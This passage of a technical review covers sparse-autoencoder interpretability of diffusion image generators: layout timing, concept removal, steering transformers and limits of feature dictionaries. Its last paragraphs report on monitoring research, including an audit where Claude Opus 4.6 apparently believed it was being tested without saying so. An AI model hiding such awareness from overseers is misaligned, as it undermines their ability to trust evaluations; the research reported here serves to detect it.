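They then used the labelled features to predict where each object in a prompt would appear in the final image. On 5,000 new prompts, the bottleneck features at the first step gave an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's prediction of the image was still a featureless blur. A mask covering the whole picture scores 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it, so this result needs to be compared with simple guesses. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle step, which suggests that the layout was mostly settled by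 then.

Interventions on the bottleneck support this timing. In one test, the researchers tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and in another, they added a style feature everywhere.

| Stage of denoising | Confining an object | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Object appears in the chosen quarter | Composition changes, style does not |
| Middle | Layout stays the same, with some distortion | Style changes, composition does not |
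| Final | Minor local changes | Minor changes in texture |

At the middle stage, trying to move a book into the upper left turned a teacup there into a book. Adding the same concept at different stages can therefore have different effects.

The evidence about early style is weaker. Tinaz and colleagues chose the style features at the middle step, then matched them to features at other steps by comparing their labels. Those labels are lists of objects, so the early "cartoon" feature may not represent cartoons. The early layout edits also required strong interventions, which the researchers attribute partly to the U-Net's skip connections carrying information around the bottleneck.

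### Removing a concept

Concept removal is a more practical test, since developers may want a generator to stop producing a particular artist's style or harmful content. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) used the UnlearnCanvas benchmark's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. It trained one dictionary for styles and one for objects, each on a different block in the second half of the U-Net.

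The training set had 80 prompts per object, each used once without a style and once with each of the 50 styles, for 81,600 prompts in total. Unlike Tinaz and colleagues, they trained each dictionary on all 50 denoising steps together. This comes to about a billion vectors per block, or 2.7 TB at 16 bits per number.

To find the features for a concept, the method scores each feature by its share of the total activation on images with the concept minus its share on images without it. Most features score close to zero. During generation, the method multiplies the activations of high-scoring features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active.

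Cywiński and Deja report state-of-the-art results on the benchmark. Their method could also remove several concepts at once and resisted adversarial attacks meant to restore the unwanted content. This is good evidence that a few features can control a concept. But the negative multiplier pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of just switching the feature off. The dictionaries were also trained using prompts that name the same styles and objects the benchmark tests, so a dictionary trained on general images might not separate these concepts as well.

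### Diffusion transformers

Surkov and colleagues also trained a dictionary on layer 18 of FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion transformer, using a million prompts. They kept a random 10% of the positions in each image, which left about 410 million vectors. Adding a feature to the output of layer 18 and every later layer produced recognisable edits, including in the 25-step model FLUX.1-dev. The evidence for these edits consists of example images.

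*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, training 150 sparse autoencoders on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The autoencoders covered five layers of each model, three ways of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the activations. Some reconstructed activations accurately, but many of their features were unused or were active in too few images to interpret.

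The method finds a feature from a text description. For each feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, each from a different image, and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a network that matches images with text. When a user searches for "red dress", the method returns the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of that text. This sometimes finds a feature for dresses in general, so a second version subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching.

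The steering test covered 100 target appearances, such as a colour, material or texture, each in ten contexts, for a total of 1,000 cases. The researchers added the chosen feature's vector to the activations inside the object's outline at every denoising step. They compared this with an "oracle" that uses activations from both the original image and a generated example of the target. A single feature achieved up to 86% of the oracle's gain in similarity to the description. The subtraction increased the average gain but did not consistently protect the rest of the picture.

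This shows that individual features can steer transformers, but 86% is probably optimistic. It is the highest figure among the setups Xu and colleagues tested, and they chose the best intervention strength for each case after seeing the scores. They also used SigLIP 2 to select the feature and to score the result, so any mistakes it makes in matching images with text could affect both steps.

### Reconstruction error, splitting and labels

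The strongest argument for sparse autoencoders is that they work on large generators and produce features that are easier to test directly than response maps or geodesics. But a feature can produce the expected edit without being part of a complete or unique description of the model.

One problem is reconstruction error. The SDXL Turbo dictionaries left 26–41% of the variance unexplained with 10 active features and 21–34% with 20. Allowing more active features reduces the error but makes each activation harder to interpret. To avoid damaging the image, all four studies either change the original activation directly or add the error back after the edit. This solves the problem for editing, but the unexplained part still has no interpretation. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models, also cautions that the features are not guaranteed to be exhaustive.

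The features a dictionary learns depend on its size. In the two-coordinate example, "red" and "dress" together reconstruct the activation perfectly, so with λ = 0.1 their loss is 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36. The loss for "red dress" alone is lower, at 0.0036 + 0.1 × 2.58 ≈ 0.26. Training therefore favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it. The "red" feature is then inactive on red dresses, so a researcher who looked only at that feature would wrongly conclude that the picture contained nothing red.

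A concept can also be spread over several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) raises this objection to SAeUron, noting that the spread increases the computation needed to remove a concept. It uses labelled concepts during training to match features to concepts more closely. *CASL* keeps the unsupervised dictionary, then learns a linear map from its features to human-defined concepts. Both approaches make known concepts easier to find but lose some of the dictionary's ability to reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

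Labels chosen after training can be wrong too. Surkov and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the composition block's features from example images, then generated images from the 100 captions closest to each name. On average, the named feature was active somewhere in 60% of these images, compared with 6% of random ones, so the names are informative but imprecise. GPT-4o's names for features in the other three blocks were not good enough to use.

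Tinaz and colleagues avoid using language models to label features because the resulting labels can depend on the wording of the prompt and usually draw on only a few dozen images. Their own method uses many more images, but its labels can only name objects. Xu and colleagues keep the image patches as evidence, so a user can check what a feature responds to. They also cite research on language models which found that features do not always produce the concepts they respond to, so even an accurate label has to be tested by intervening on the feature.

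### Neurons, principal components and random networks

In the composition block, Surkov and colleagues found that sparse features were more specific than principal components, the simpler kind of direction that GANSpace uses in GANs. The sparse features scored 0.76 for specificity, compared with 0.66 for the first 50 principal components and 0.58 for the full set. The editing test did not include principal components, so they might still work just as well for editing.

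Neurons have recently attracted new interest. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are the right units to study. The essay's main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

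In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron in a language model adds to the output instead of what activates it. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Surkov and colleagues found neurons less specific than sparse features in SDXL Turbo, but they judged specificity by what activates a neuron. Repeating their comparison using the neurons' effects on the image would be a fairer test.

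*Steering LLMs?* addresses the related criticism that simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders, and finds that sparse autoencoders can outperform those baselines. In image generators, copying whole activations works well, which suggests that the better method depends on whether the user needs fine control.

Training the same kind of dictionary on a generator with random or shuffled weights would also help. A feature's top images could look consistent partly because patches with similar colours and edges tend to produce similar activations in almost any network. Surkov and colleagues' random baseline does not rule this out, because it compares random images. Wang and Ponce used a similar control when they shuffled the weights of GANs to show that training caused the GANs' uneven geometry.

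### What a feature list omits

A feature list does not give distances. Every feature vector in the SDXL Turbo dictionaries has length one, but equal steps along two of them can change the image by very different amounts. When Surkov and colleagues strongly reduced features by the same multiple of their activation, pixels in the active area changed by an average of 148 in the composition block and 69 in the bottleneck, on a scale up to 765. (The table's caption gives the columns for the inside and outside of the active area in the opposite order to the text, probably by mistake.)

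A Jacobian–vector product from the layer to the image gives the effect of one feature on the image. A researcher can compare all 5,120 features on a single measure, such as CLIP similarity to a prompt, by running one backward pass from that measure to the layer and taking the dot product of the resulting gradient with each feature vector.

Boundaries are harder to recover from a list of active features. The list can show that a lion feature is active in one image and a mountain feature in another, but not where in the starting noise the switch happens. TopK also creates its own boundaries, where a tiny change in the activation can completely change the list. In the two-coordinate example with k = 1, the activation (1, 2.99) activates "red dress", while (1, 3.01) activates only "dress". Researchers could check for such boundaries by densely sampling a plane of noise and comparing changes in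 the active features with changes in the images.

A dictionary also gives each feature one fixed direction, even though the directions that change the image most can differ between latent codes. In one example from Xu and colleagues, doubling the intervention strength nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture without bringing the object closer to the description. Measuring the local geometry at points along a feature's direction could show where the feature stops having its intended effect.

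### A change of priorities in language-model research

Sparse autoencoders became popular through research on language models, where some leading teams have since scaled back their goal of explaining a whole network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the move by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

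A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the team needs interpretability now to catch misaligned behaviour and find its causes. The team is also concerned that more capable models put less of their reasoning into words, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly. These reasons come from safety work on language models and are not evidence that feature dictionaries fail in image generators.

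*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to read activations by translating them into text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The text replaces the sparse list of features, so nobody has to label thousands of dictionary entries. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods.
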